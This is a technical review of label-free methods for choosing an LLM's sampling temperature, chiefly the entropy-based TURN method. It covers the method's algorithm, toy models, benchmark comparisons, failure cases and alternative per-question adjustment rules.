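The even spread never beat T = 0.6 here. It wasted many draws at temperatures where the programs almost never worked, up to 2.0 for three of the models and 4.2 for Qwen3-8B. A narrower range would have wasted fewer, but choosing one requires some idea of which temperatures work well.

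Using a temperature tuned on the mathematics benchmark lowered the LiveCodeBench score by at most 3 points compared with tuning on LiveCodeBench itself. Using one tuned on Hi-ToM lowered it by between 17 and 59 points. Orly and colleagues used a version of Hi-ToM with 15 possible answers to each question. They kept only the questions that a model got right less than 30 percent of the time at every temperature in a first round of sampling. Sixty-four random guesses among 15 options include the right answer 99 percent of the time. The very high temperatures that did best on Hi-ToM may therefore have worked partly by making the guesses more varied, which doesn't help with writing programs.

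Changing the mix of easy and hard questions matters much less than changing the kind of task. Orly and colleagues gave the questions random weights, chose the best temperature for the weighted set and then scored it on the original one. They measured how uneven the weights were by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for equal weights and about 3 if 5 percent of the questions share all the weight. For Mistral on LiveCodeBench, the chosen temperature lost less than 10 percent of the original score in roughly 90 percent of the weightings with a divergence above 3, and in 99 percent of those with a divergence between 1 and 2. The choice was less reliable with only four draws per question.

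They also applied the temperature chosen on a whole benchmark to parts of it, such as one subject in MATH-500 or one difficulty level in LiveCodeBench. This caused a loss of 10 percent or more in only 15 of 2,688 cases, all with four draws or fewer. So a labelled set can be useful even if its questions are somewhat easier or harder than the real ones, as long as the task is similar and the evaluator tunes for the same number of draws.

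Wu and colleagues propose a way to save computation without labels when spreading samples over several temperatures. They leave out three of the 12 temperatures (0.1 to 0.3) and sample in rounds, drawing one answer per remaining temperature in each round. They stop sampling on a question once the same answer has at least 80 percent of the votes at every temperature. Averaged over the five benchmarks, this saved 46 percent of the computation for Qwen3-8B and 27 percent for Qwen3-0.6B. Leaving out the three temperatures accounts for 25 percentage points of each saving, so early stopping added only 2 points for the smaller model.

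The pooled score stayed the same on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. On Hi-ToM it fell from 55.0 to 42.0 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, presumably because the samples often agreed on a wrong answer at every temperature and sampling stopped before reaching the right one. Wu and colleagues also tried to identify easy questions by their entropy, but typical entropy varied too much between benchmarks for a single rule to work.

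Neither study measured the accuracy of a vote across mixed temperatures, so these results may not carry over to majority voting. With many draws, such a vote returns the answer with the highest average share over the temperatures used. Suppose the correct answer gets 35 percent of the draws at a low temperature and the leading wrong answer gets 45 percent, while at a higher temperature they get 36 and 30 percent. An even mix gives them 35.5 and 37.5 percent, so the vote is wrong, although it would have been right at the higher temperature alone. With a perfect selector, draws at a bad temperature only use up part of the sampling budget, but in a vote they can also change a correct result to a wrong one.

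## How TURN picks a temperature from entropy

Mixing temperatures in a majority vote can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so an evaluator who uses voting needs a single good temperature. TURN (Turning Point Temperature Selection) is Du and colleagues' method for finding one without labels. They assume that raising the temperature is useful until the text starts to become incoherent, and they use the model's token-level entropy to estimate the temperature at which that happens.

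### The entropy jump

When Du and colleagues had models answer questions at a series of temperatures, average entropy rose slowly at first and then jumped. Some rise is inevitable, because a higher temperature flattens every distribution. To test whether flattening could also explain the jump, they made the model reproduce its greedy-decoding answer word for word and computed the entropy at each step with the higher temperature applied. In this control, the temperature still flattened each distribution but could not change the text.

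On this fixed text, entropy stayed low at temperatures where it had jumped in freely sampled text. Most of the jump must therefore come from the sampled text itself, since odd tokens make the model's later predictions less certain. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2. On a fixed set of factual prompts, the average entropy of the next token rose gradually between T = 0.1 and T = 2.5.

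Du and colleagues infer that the jump marks a substantial drop in quality, but the control doesn't quite establish that. Greedy text consists of the most probable token at each step, so a correct but less typical answer would probably have higher entropy too. A stricter test would use correct answers sampled at a moderate temperature as the fixed text.

Researchers have found other thresholds besides the jump. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) measures how quickly a model's distribution over ten-token outputs changes with temperature, and finds peaks near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. The second peak also appears in a basic program that draws words by their overall frequency and ignores context, so a peak of that kind can't be a sign that a text has gone off course. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical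 Languages* (2026) cites another report of a threshold, in GPT-2 at about T = 0.1. The temperature TURN looks for is a feature of one particular curve, and its usefulness for choosing a setting depends on how closely it matches the temperature that gives the best accuracy.

### The algorithm

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect questions of the kind that the model will face. They don't need answers.
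2. Pick one at random and have the model answer it once at each temperature on a grid, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.5.
3. At every token of each answer, compute the entropy over the 1,000 likeliest tokens, with that answer's temperature applied. Average this over the answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 40 times and average the results at each temperature, which gives H(T).
5. Take the logarithm of H(T) and compute its second difference, which shows which way the curve bends:

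$$D(T) = \log H(T+0.1) - 2\log H(T) + \log H(T-0.1)$$

6. Find the lowest temperature at which D(T) is positive. This is the entropy turning point. Use it unchanged for majority voting and add 0.1 for best-of-N.

Since each question goes through the whole grid, the same questions count at every temperature, and differences in difficulty mostly cancel out.

On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, slower growth curves downward (concave), and faster growth curves upward (convex). When only a few tokens are plausible, ordinary flattening tends to give a concave curve. For two tokens whose logits differ by g, the entropy at low temperature is roughly (g/T)e^(−g/T), whose logarithm rises more and more slowly. A switch to convex means that entropy has begun to grow faster than exponentially.

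The published pseudocode starts its temperature grid at T = 0, where the entropy is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so an implementation should start at 0.1 instead. Each second difference requires a grid point on either side, so the lowest turning point the method can then find is 0.2, and the grid must extend at least one step past the true turning point.

The pseudocode also accepts the first positive value, although Du and colleagues describe the turning point in the text as a change from negative to positive. Entropy is small at low temperatures, so a small random error can be a large percentage of it and produce a false bend. Requiring a negative value first, or two positive values in a row, would make the pseudocode less likely to select a false bend.

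### A worked series

Suppose the average entropies from T = 0.3 to T = 0.7 are 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.37.

| T | Entropy | Natural logarithm | Change from previous | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | −1.609 | – | – |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | −1.427 | 0.182 | −0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | −1.273 | 0.154 | −0.021 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | −1.139 | 0.134 | +0.012 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | −0.994 | 0.145 | – |

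The last column comes from unrounded figures. The second difference first turns positive at T = 0.6, so TURN would use 0.6 for majority voting and 0.7 for best-of-N.

The same rule works without logarithms. The entropy grows by 20 percent in the first step, then by 17, 14 and 16 percent, and the turning point is where the percentage stops shrinking. This is the first temperature at which the product of the two neighbouring entropies exceeds the square of the entropy at that temperature. At T = 0.6, the product is 0.28 × 0.37 = 0.1036 and the square is 0.32² = 0.1024.

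Those two numbers are close, so a small change in entropy can move the turning point. If the entropy at T = 0.7 were 0.36 instead of 0.37, the second difference at 0.6 would be −0.016 and the turning point would move to 0.7 or beyond. But an error of one grid step often lowers accuracy only slightly, because accuracy is fairly flat near its peak.

TURN can choose quite different temperatures for different models. For majority voting on competition problems, it chose 0.7 for Llemma-7B, a base model for mathematics, and 1.1 for a version tuned on such problems. In both cases, the turning point matched the temperature with the highest accuracy.

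### Getting the right probabilities

The entropy in step 3 has to be calculated with temperature applied, but inference software often reports probabilities without it. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, now returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output by default, as if T were 1. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's API typically does the same. An evaluator who used these values unchanged would measure only the indirect effect of temperature, as Wu and colleagues did on purpose, and could get a different turning point.

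vLLM has a setting that returns processed log-probabilities instead, but these also include the truncation rule. With top-k at 20, only 20 tokens would remain and the entropy could never exceed the logarithm of 20, about 3.0. It may be simpler to take the raw log-probabilities, divide each by T, exponentiate and rescale. This gives the right ratios because a log-probability differs from its logit only by a constant, which cancels out in the softmax.

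Rescaling the 1,000 probabilities to add up to one makes little difference at low temperatures, where those tokens hold nearly all the probability, but a large difference at extremely high ones. If all 128,000 vocabulary tokens were equally likely, the entropy calculated over 1,000 of them would be 0.09 without rescaling and 6.9 with it. Without rescaling, the measured entropy could therefore fall as the text became completely random.

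vLLM also returns at most 20 log-probabilities per token unless the user raises the limit. An answer in *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, warns that asking for more slows generation considerably.

TURN should use the same truncation rule as the real evaluation, because the rule determines which unlikely tokens the model can write. Du and colleagues used top-k for their mathematics problems but no truncation for programming. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) forced eight models to write 8,000-token texts under 22 sampler settings. Every top-p setting had collapsed by T = 1.6. Quality held at temperatures up to T = 3 with a strict form of top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature doesn't change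 which tokens top-nσ keeps, so there may be no collapse for TURN to detect.

### A toy model of the jump

To explain why entropy jumps, Du and colleagues simulated a process that picks one token at a time from two groups. Ten tokens are proper, with logits drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 30,000 are improper, all with a logit of −10. Each improper token is very unlikely, but there are 3,000 times as many improper tokens as proper ones.

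The starting error rate is the improper tokens' share of the total probability at temperature T. Each proper token has a weight of e^(z/T), where z is its logit. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expected value of this is e^(1/(2T²)). Replacing the proper tokens' total weight by its expected value gives

$$x_{\text{init}} \approx \frac{30{,}000\,e^{-10/T}}{10\,e^{1/(2T^2)} + 30{,}000\,e^{-10/T}}$$

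At T = 0.7, the improper tokens have a total weight of 30,000 × e^(−14.29), or 0.019, and the proper tokens 10 × e^(1.02), or 27.7. The error rate is the improper tokens' share of the combined weight, about 0.07 percent. At T = 1, the weights are 1.36 and 16.5, and the error rate is about 8 percent.

| T | Weight of proper tokens | Weight of improper tokens | Starting error rate | Entropy from improper tokens |
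|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40.1 | 0.002 | 0.004% | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 27.7 | 0.019 | 0.07% | 0.012 |
| 0.8 | 21.8 | 0.11 | 0.5% | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 18.5 | 0.45 | 2.4% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 16.5 | 1.36 | 7.6% | 0.98 |

The last column is x ln(30,000/x), where x is the error rate. These figures are approximate because the simulation draws random logits for the proper tokens, so their real total varies.

The error rate x then changes as the simulated text grows. After an improper token, it rises to 1 − (1 − x)^α. After a proper token, it falls to x^α, but never below its starting value. The constant α is greater than 1 and sets how strongly each token affects the next. Du and colleagues tried values of α from 1.5 to 3 and averaged the entropy over 500 simulated texts of 512 tokens each.

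With α = 2, an error at T = 0.7 raises the error rate only from 0.07 to 0.14 percent, and the next token is almost certainly proper, which brings the rate back down. At T = 1, successive errors raise the rate from 7.6 percent to 15, 27, 47 and then 72 percent. Apart from the effect of the lower limit, the error rate tends to fall when it is below 50 percent and rise when it is above. There is no upper limit, so a text whose error rate gets well past 50 percent rarely recovers. Nearly half of the 512-token texts collapse this way if the starting rate is exactly 7.6 percent, compared with fewer than one in 500 at 2.4 percent, the rate for T = 0.9.

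The simulated entropy curve looks much like the real ones. It rises gently while a higher temperature mainly spreads the choice among proper tokens, then steeply after a turning point, as the share of improper tokens grows quickly. This supports choosing a temperature near the turning point, where the answers are already varied but most still make sense.

But the bend in the toy model doesn't seem to depend much on errors causing more errors. The table leaves out that effect entirely, and the improper tokens' contribution to entropy still grows about eightyfold between T = 0.7 and T = 1. Du and colleagues likewise found that α had little effect on where the turning point fell, although it changed how fast the text deteriorated afterwards.

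This makes the toy model a poor match for the paper's own control experiment. If a simulated text contained only proper tokens, its error rate would stay at the starting value, but improper tokens would still add almost one unit of entropy at T = 1. The toy model's entropy would therefore rise clearly on fixed text, whereas the real model's stayed low. Context probably matters more in real models than the simulation allows. In a familiar passage, the wrong tokens may have logits far more than 10 below those of the right ones, and the gap may shrink only after something odd appears.

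### Evidence for its two assumptions

Real logits separate into roughly the two groups. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Top-nσ* that most tokens' logits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct follow a bell curve, while a few outliers far above it hold most of the probability. The highest logit was typically more than ten standard deviations above the mean.

The toy model gives every improper token the same logit, and replacing that with a bell curve would change the results. If the logits had a standard deviation of 1.9, which Tang and colleagues treat as typical, the most likely improper tokens would already cause errors at moderate temperatures. With everything else unchanged, the starting error rate would rise from 2.6 percent at T = 0.7 to 33 percent at T = 1. The increase would be 13-fold instead of 113-fold, which might make the bend harder to find.

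Roush and colleagues tested whether the unlikely tokens cause the collapse. They chose the permitted tokens at T = 1 before applying the higher temperature, so it could change the odds among those tokens but not admit new ones. With min-p and two similar rules, text quality at T = 3 was between 4.1 and 4.6 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 when they applied the temperature first. A flatter distribution did little harm as long as it covered only plausible tokens.

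There is also good evidence that errors lead to more errors, though not for every model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. The earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned at length before answering.

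Those mistakes were wrong sums in earlier turns rather than stray tokens mid-sentence, so the comparison with TURN is loose. A reasoning model that recovers well from mistakes might correspond to a low α. Since α hardly moves the turning point in the simulation, such a model's entropy curve could bend at a temperature where its answers are still good. TURN would then choose too low a temperature.

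### What the method needs

TURN needs control over the temperature and access to the probabilities of many tokens at each step, which rules out some commercial models. It also needs a batch of similar questions, because it finds one turning point for the whole batch. If half the questions start to produce incoherent text at T = 0.6 and the rest stay coherent until T = 1, the first half's rising entropy will soon dominate the average, and TURN will tend to choose a temperature too low for the second half.

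TURN needs only a modest number of sampled answers. Du, Yang and Welleck repeated the estimate 50 times for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. With ten answers per temperature, the chosen temperature had a standard deviation of 0.14, more than one grid step. With 40 it fell to 0.07, and with 800 to 0.03. They consider 40 enough, at least for that model and task, which comes to 600 answers on a grid of 15 temperatures. Their released code defaults to 32 per temperature. It takes a file of questions, with no field for correct answers, and has a switch for voting or best-of-N.

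That switch controls the 0.1 in the last step, and this number does come from labelled data. Du and colleagues used the MATH answer key to measure the average gap between the best temperatures for best-of-N and for voting. They rounded the gap of 0.092 to 0.1 and used it unchanged on programming tasks.

The offset of zero for voting also depends on labels. Du and colleagues chose it because the turning point already lined up with the best voting temperature. A new user needs no labelled answers but relies on both offsets carrying over from the models and problems Du and colleagues used to set them. The 0.1 offset may be less dependable. It assumes a selector that never errs, and it stays the same whether the evaluator draws ten answers or a thousand, although the best temperature for pass@K can keep rising with the number of draws.

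## How well entropy-based selection has been shown to work

Du and colleagues compared TURN with a full search that used the answer key. They used their sweeps of 13 models on 200 MATH problems, with majority voting, and 13 models on 100 MBPP problems, where unit tests act as a perfect selector. All scores are for 128 answers per question.

On average, TURN's temperature scored 0.32 points below the best temperature on MATH and 0.59 points below it on MBPP. In 13 of the 26 cases, it scored as well as the best. Du and colleagues also found that it fell within the near-optimal range, where accuracy is within two points of the peak, for 12 of the 13 models on MATH and 11 of the 13 on MBPP.

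MBPP is the fairer test because Du and colleagues set both of TURN's offsets using MATH. The 0.1 that TURN adds for best-of-N clearly improved the results on MBPP. Without it, the average loss would have been 1.1 points, and only 8 of the 13 choices would have been near-optimal by the ranges Du and colleagues published.

### Good and bad defaults

Du and colleagues also scored six fixed temperatures. For each setting, the table shows the average number of points lost compared with the best temperature, and the number of models for which the setting was near-optimal, counted from their ranges.

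| Setting | MATH, loss | MATH, near-optimal | MBPP, loss | MBPP, near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.1 | 8.6 | 0 of 13 | 22.5 | 0 of 13 |
| T = 0.3 | 3.5 | 4 of 13 | 10.7 | 0 of 13 |
| T = 0.5 | 1.0 | 11 of 13 | 5.1 | 2 of 13 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.8 | 12 of 13 | 1.5 | 10 of 13 |
| T = 0.9 | 3.1 | 5 of 13 | 0.9 | 12 of 13 |
| T = 1.1 | 7.2 | 5 of 13 | 4.2 | 7 of 13 |
| TURN | 0.3 | 12 of 13 | 0.6 | 11 of 13 |

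Someone who ran these programming tests at T = 0.1, perhaps to make the results more repeatable, would have underestimated the models by more than 22 points on average. They could have avoided an error that large without TURN, because T = 0.7 comes within 1.5 points of the best temperature on both benchmarks.

TURN's advantage over a good default temperature is half a point or less. It beat T = 0.7 by 0.5 points on MATH. On MBPP, Du and colleagues report a margin of 0.4 points over T = 0.9, but they seem to have rounded TURN's loss down from 0.59 to 0.5, which would make the margin closer to 0.3. T = 0.9 was also near-optimal for one more model than TURN's choice was.

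This comparison is somewhat unfair to TURN, because Du and colleagues needed the answer keys to find that 0.7 was the best of the six temperatures on MATH and 0.9 the best on MBPP. An evaluator without labels might well have used one temperature for both. The best single temperature was 0.7, which lost 1.15 points on average, compared with about 0.5 for TURN. The gap would be larger, and a method like TURN most useful, for a model or task whose best temperature is far from the usual defaults, but these benchmarks contain few such cases.

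### Three misses

On MATH, TURN missed the two-point range for only one model, Llama-3.2-3B, a base model that did best at T = 0.3. TURN chose 0.6, which scored one point below the best. A loss that small should have put 0.6 inside the range, so the published ranges and losses are slightly inconsistent.

The other two misses were on MBPP, where TURN chose T = 1.0 for both versions of deepseek-coder-7b. The base model's range was 0.7 to 0.9, and it lost 2.7 points, the largest loss in the test. The instruction-tuned version's range was 1.1 to 1.3, and it lost 1.8 points. Together they account for almost 60 percent of the total loss on MBPP. No single temperature could have suited both models, and the entropy curve did not show the difference that tuning had made between them.

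### What half a point is worth

An average advantage of half a point could easily be luck. On 200 questions, it amounts to one question per model. Suppose two settings give different results on ten of the 200 questions for each model. The difference in one model's score then has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaging over 13 models reduces this to about 0.44 points if their results are independent, and to a larger figure if the models tend to gain and lose on the same questions. Du and colleagues don't give margins of error for these averages. The losses of 8.6 and 22.5 points at T = 0.1 are far too large to be luck.

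The number of near-optimal choices is also less impressive than it looks. TURN's temperature was near-optimal 88 percent of the time across the two benchmarks, but the figure for always using T = 0.7 would have been 85 percent. For a temperature picked at random from 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.5, it would have been 38 percent, partly because some near-optimal ranges are very wide, such as 0.5 to 1.5 for a Mistral model tuned on mathematics.

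Du and colleagues emphasise a correlation of 0.9998 on MATH between each model's accuracy at TURN's temperature and its best accuracy at any temperature. On MBPP it was 0.9913. These correlations are high mostly because some models are much better than others at any reasonable temperature. If the best scores of 13 models were evenly spaced from 20 to 80 percent, a method that lost exactly ten points on every model would have a correlation of 1. One that lost a random amount between zero and ten points would typically have a correlation of about 0.99. The average drop from each model's best accuracy is a much better measure of how well TURN works.

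### Estimating the curve from fewer answers

For the main results, Du and colleagues estimated entropy from eight answers per question at each temperature, or 1,600 answers on MATH and 800 on MBPP. They call this excessive. In their repeated estimates with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, smaller numbers led to these losses:

| Answers per temperature | Average loss in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 points |
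| 40 | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 0.1 points |
| 800 | 0.0 points |

With ten answers, the loss is about as large as the average loss from using T = 0.7. With 40, it removes some but not all of TURN's advantage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is near-optimal from 0.3 to 0.7 and TURN chose 0.6, so small errors in either direction do little harm. Other models might be more sensitive to such errors. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, TURN chose 0.7, the top of its near-optimal range, so an error of one step upwards would fall outside that range.

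Whether the extra sampling is worthwhile depends on the size of the evaluation. Voting over 128 answers to each of 200 questions requires 25,600 answers, so the 600 that TURN needs would add about 2 percent. A set of ten hacking challenges with ten attempts each, like one of Meta's, requires only 100 attempts, and TURN would need six times that many.

### Conditions the test didn't cover

The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. TURN chose a temperature of 0.9 without any loss for one Mistral model trained by reinforcement learning, but that model, like the others, had to finish within 1,024 tokens.

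That limit matters because longer answers have more chances to go wrong. A model that writes long answers might therefore need a lower temperature, unless it is good at recovering from mistakes. The turning point might move down by the same amount, but nobody has checked.

Du and colleagues scored TURN only with 128 answers per question. Votes over fewer answers do best at lower temperatures, so TURN would probably choose too high a temperature for a vote over five answers. The MBPP results also may not apply to best-of-N with a reward model, because a reward model can make mistakes.

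### A case where raising the temperature lowers entropy

TURN assumes that entropy rises with temperature and begins to rise faster when the answers get worse. For a single draw, the first part is a theorem. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof using β = 1/T:

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Here H is the entropy of the draw and Var(z) is the variance of the drawn token's logit. A variance can't be negative, so entropy never falls as the temperature rises.

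The theorem doesn't extend to whole answers. It would if decoders could apply the temperature to the probabilities of complete texts, but there are far too many possible texts. Decoders instead apply it to one token at a time, which also changes how often the model reaches each context. Mattei and Loureiro use a model that writes just two tokens, each 0 or 1, to show that this can reverse the effect.

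At T = 1, the first token has a 51 percent chance of being 1. The second token also has a 51 percent chance of being 1 if the first was 1, but only a 1 percent chance if the first was 0. The entropies below are calculated from these probabilities.

| Temperature | Chance that the first token is 1 | Entropy of first token | Average entropy of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.1 | 59.9% | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 |
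| T = 0.5 | 52.0% | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 |
| T = 1 | 51.0% | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 |
| T = 2 | 50.5% | 0.693 | 0.501 | 1.194 |

Between T = 0.1 and T = 0.5, the total entropy falls by about 2 percent. At T = 0.1, the model starts with its slightly preferred token, 1, about 60 percent of the time, and what follows is unpredictable. Raising the temperature makes it start with 0 more often, and the next token is then almost certain. The resulting drop in the next token's average entropy outweighs the small increase in the first token's entropy.

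TURN averages entropy over the tokens of an answer. In this example, the expected value of that average is half the expected total, so it falls in the same way. On a grid that starts at 0.1, the logarithm of the curve is already convex at T = 0.2, so TURN would choose that temperature even though the bend there is unrelated to the quality of the text.

Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether this matters for real language models. The effect is small even in an example built to show it, and the curves that Du and colleagues measured rise with temperature. But a curve can bend because the model reaches different contexts, not only because the text gets worse.

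### Does lower entropy mean better answers?

Wu and colleagues compared the entropy of correct and incorrect answers from Qwen3-4B, always computing it from the probabilities at T = 1. On easy and medium questions, correct answers had higher entropy than incorrect ones at low sampling temperatures. As the temperature increased, the entropy of correct answers rose smoothly while that of incorrect answers rose much faster, so correct answers had lower entropy at high temperatures. On questions that the model never solved, entropy rose quickly.

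On a hard question from the AIME mathematics contest, the correct answers didn't reliably have lower entropy than the incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model "knows it knows" only when a question is easy. This is plausible, but only 2 of the 1,024 answers to that question were correct, and two answers are weak evidence of a pattern. If each correct answer had an 80 percent chance of being below the typical entropy of the incorrect ones, at least one of the two would be above it 36 percent of the time.

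*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) offers more systematic evidence, from a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on 500 MATH problems. It compares several statistics by their AUROC, the chance that a statistic ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The best statistics scored between 0.78 and 0.84 at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.0. The average entropy that TURN uses wasn't among them, although it became more informative as the temperature rose. Some of the best statistics were totals over the whole answer, which may work partly because wrong answers tend to be longer.

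How uncertainty changes during an answer may matter more than its average level. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) estimates uncertainty after each reasoning step by sampling several completions from that point. With completions sampled at T = 0.7, the model was right 69 percent of the time when its uncertainty moved steadily in one direction and 47 percent of the time otherwise. The gap ranged from 14 to 23 percentage points across the four temperatures tested.

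These studies support a link between entropy and correctness, but they don't directly test the assumption behind TURN. They mostly test whether entropy can identify the right answer among several, whereas TURN relies on the average entropy curve bending at the temperature where quality begins to fall. Either could be true without the other. A direct test would compare each model's turning point with the temperature at which its single-sample accuracy starts to drop. Du and colleagues' sweeps contain the data for this.

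### Reasoning models and the lack of replications

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated TURN or tested it on a reasoning model. In the closest later work, Orly and colleagues cite TURN but compare their mixtures with single temperatures and an even spread rather than with TURN.

The two papers allow one rough check, because both tested a version of Mistral 7B Instruct on MATH problems. TURN's turning point for this model was 0.7, which becomes 0.8 for best-of-N, and Orly and colleagues found that 0.7 was best for 256 draws. The agreement is good, but it covers only one model, on a benchmark that Du and colleagues had also used.

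The evidence for reasoning models is only indirect. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B got worse above T = 1, while a version trained by reinforcement learning performed about equally well across the temperatures they tried. On one set of competition problems at T = 0.6, the reinforcement-trained model's entropy was 0.22, roughly half the base model's. If reasoning models are similarly insensitive to temperature, TURN would usually find a good temperature for them, but almost any default would also work well.

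Averaging entropy over all tokens may also hide important differences within a long reasoning trace. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with one temperature for high-entropy "forking" tokens, where the reasoning can branch, and another for the rest. Performance on AIME problems was better when the forking tokens had the higher temperature. High entropy at those points is therefore useful, not a sign of failing text. *ERR+* (2026) finds that, in several large reasoning models, entropy falls more sharply over the course of correct reasoning than incorrect reasoning. An average over the whole answer would lose most of that information.

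Looping is a more specific danger. Reasoning models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, and repeated text is very predictable, so it has low entropy. As the temperature rises and the loops disappear, average entropy could jump even though the answers are getting better. In this invented example, the repeated text has an entropy of zero:

| Temperature | Share of text in loops | Entropy of other text | Average entropy |
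|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| T = 0.2 | 58% | 0.22 | 0.092 |
| T = 0.3 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.144 |
| T = 0.4 | 20% | 0.26 | 0.208 |

Average entropy grows by 16 percent in the first step and 56 percent in the second, so the logarithm of the curve is convex at T = 0.2. TURN would select that temperature, where more than half the text is still repetition. Without the loops, the curve would be concave over this range, and TURN would continue to higher temperatures. An evaluator could guard against this by counting loops at each temperature, which needs no answer key.

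The assumption of a single best temperature could also fail. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems. With a plain prompt, the model did best at the moderate temperatures of 0.4 and 0.7, solving 59 percent of the problems at each. With a prompt to reason step by step, it did best at the lowest and highest temperatures. A method that looks for one bend couldn't find both of those peaks. But with the plain prompt, the moderate temperatures beat T = 0 by only 5.2 points, or about two problems, so the apparent peaks could easily be noise.

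Nobody outside the company can run the test on some leading models. According to *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), users can change the temperature of the GPT-5.4 models only when reasoning is switched off. Even then, temperature may hardly matter for voting, because a vote adds little when nearly all the answers are the same. When these models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded the same work repeatedly at T = 1, each model's agreement with itself was between 0.89 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

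## Other ways to set temperature without labels, or to make it matter less

TURN sets one temperature for a whole batch of questions. Spreading the draws evenly over several temperatures avoids having to choose one, but wastes some draws. Other methods adjust the temperature for each question or each token. Truncation rules are meant to limit the harm from a high temperature, so that the choice matters less.

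### Why agreement can't choose the temperature

Choosing the temperature at which a model's answers agree most needs no answer key, but it doesn't work, because lowering the temperature raises agreement whether or not the answers improve. Orly and colleagues note that at T = 0 a model solves a question either always or never; agreement is complete in both cases. Agreement is informative at a fixed temperature, where a near-unanimous answer is usually more likely to be right than one that barely wins.

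Leaving T = 0 out of the comparison doesn't help. In the earlier example, a model has seven approaches to a question, and only the most likely one leads to a wrong answer.

| Temperature | Share of the leading answer | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 100% | Wrong |
| T = 0.1 | over 99.9% | Wrong |
| T = 0.5 | 73% | Wrong |
| T = 1 | 60% | Correct |
| T = 2 | 75% | Correct |

An evaluator who maximised agreement would pick the lowest temperature on the list and get the wrong answer. The vote is right at the temperature with the lowest agreement in the table.

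Experiments also suggest that this criterion would often choose badly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, kept adding votes until accuracy stopped changing. As they raised the temperature, single-sample accuracy tended to fall, but the vote's final accuracy tended to rise, often peaking near T = 1. With fewer votes, the best temperature was lower.

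### Adjusting the temperature for each question

Li and colleagues use agreement in a more limited way. Their rule doesn't look for the temperature with the most agreement. It checks whether the leading answer is far enough ahead for the vote to be reliable, and raises the temperature if there is room to spare. For a budget of N draws on one question, it works as follows:

1. Draw five answers at a starting temperature.
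2. Subtract the second most common answer's share of the votes from the leader's.
3. Compare this gap with a threshold of 1.16/√N. If the gap is more than 0.05 below the threshold, lower the temperature by 0.1. If it is more than 0.05 above, raise the temperature by 0.1. Otherwise leave it alone. The temperature always stays between 0.1 and 1.0.
4. Draw more answers until half the budget is gone, then repeat steps 2 and 3.
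5. Draw the other half and take a majority vote over all N answers.

The threshold comes from a statistical test. If the model's top two answers were equally likely, the gap would exceed the threshold less than about 5 percent of the time. The next table shows what the rule does after the first five draws.

| Leader's margin | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | Lower | Lower | Lower |
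| One vote | Lower | Lower | Keep |
| Two votes | Keep | Raise | Raise |
| Three or more votes | Raise | Raise | Raise |

The rule raises the temperature more readily than a 5 percent test should, for two reasons. The threshold is calculated for N draws, but the first decision uses only five. For five draws, the same formula would give a threshold of 0.52, which requires a lead of three votes. The derivation also treats the two answers' shares as independent, although every vote for one is a vote the other doesn't get. Allowing for this could raise the threshold by up to 41 percent.

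The rule needs no labels. Li and colleagues tested it on 15 models with GSM8K and MATH, using ten starting temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. With 40 draws per question, it beat a fixed temperature by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH, averaged over the models and starting temperatures. With ten draws, the gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points. At each model's best starting temperature, accuracy with 40 draws rose by only 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH.

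Those gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to a poor starting temperature. With 40 draws, the best fixed temperature beat the average one by 2.7 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MATH, so the rule recovered about a third of what an evaluator would lose by picking a temperature at random. It couldn't recover much more, because two adjustments of 0.1 can move the temperature by at most 0.2, and an evaluator who starts at T = 0.1 never gets above 0.3.

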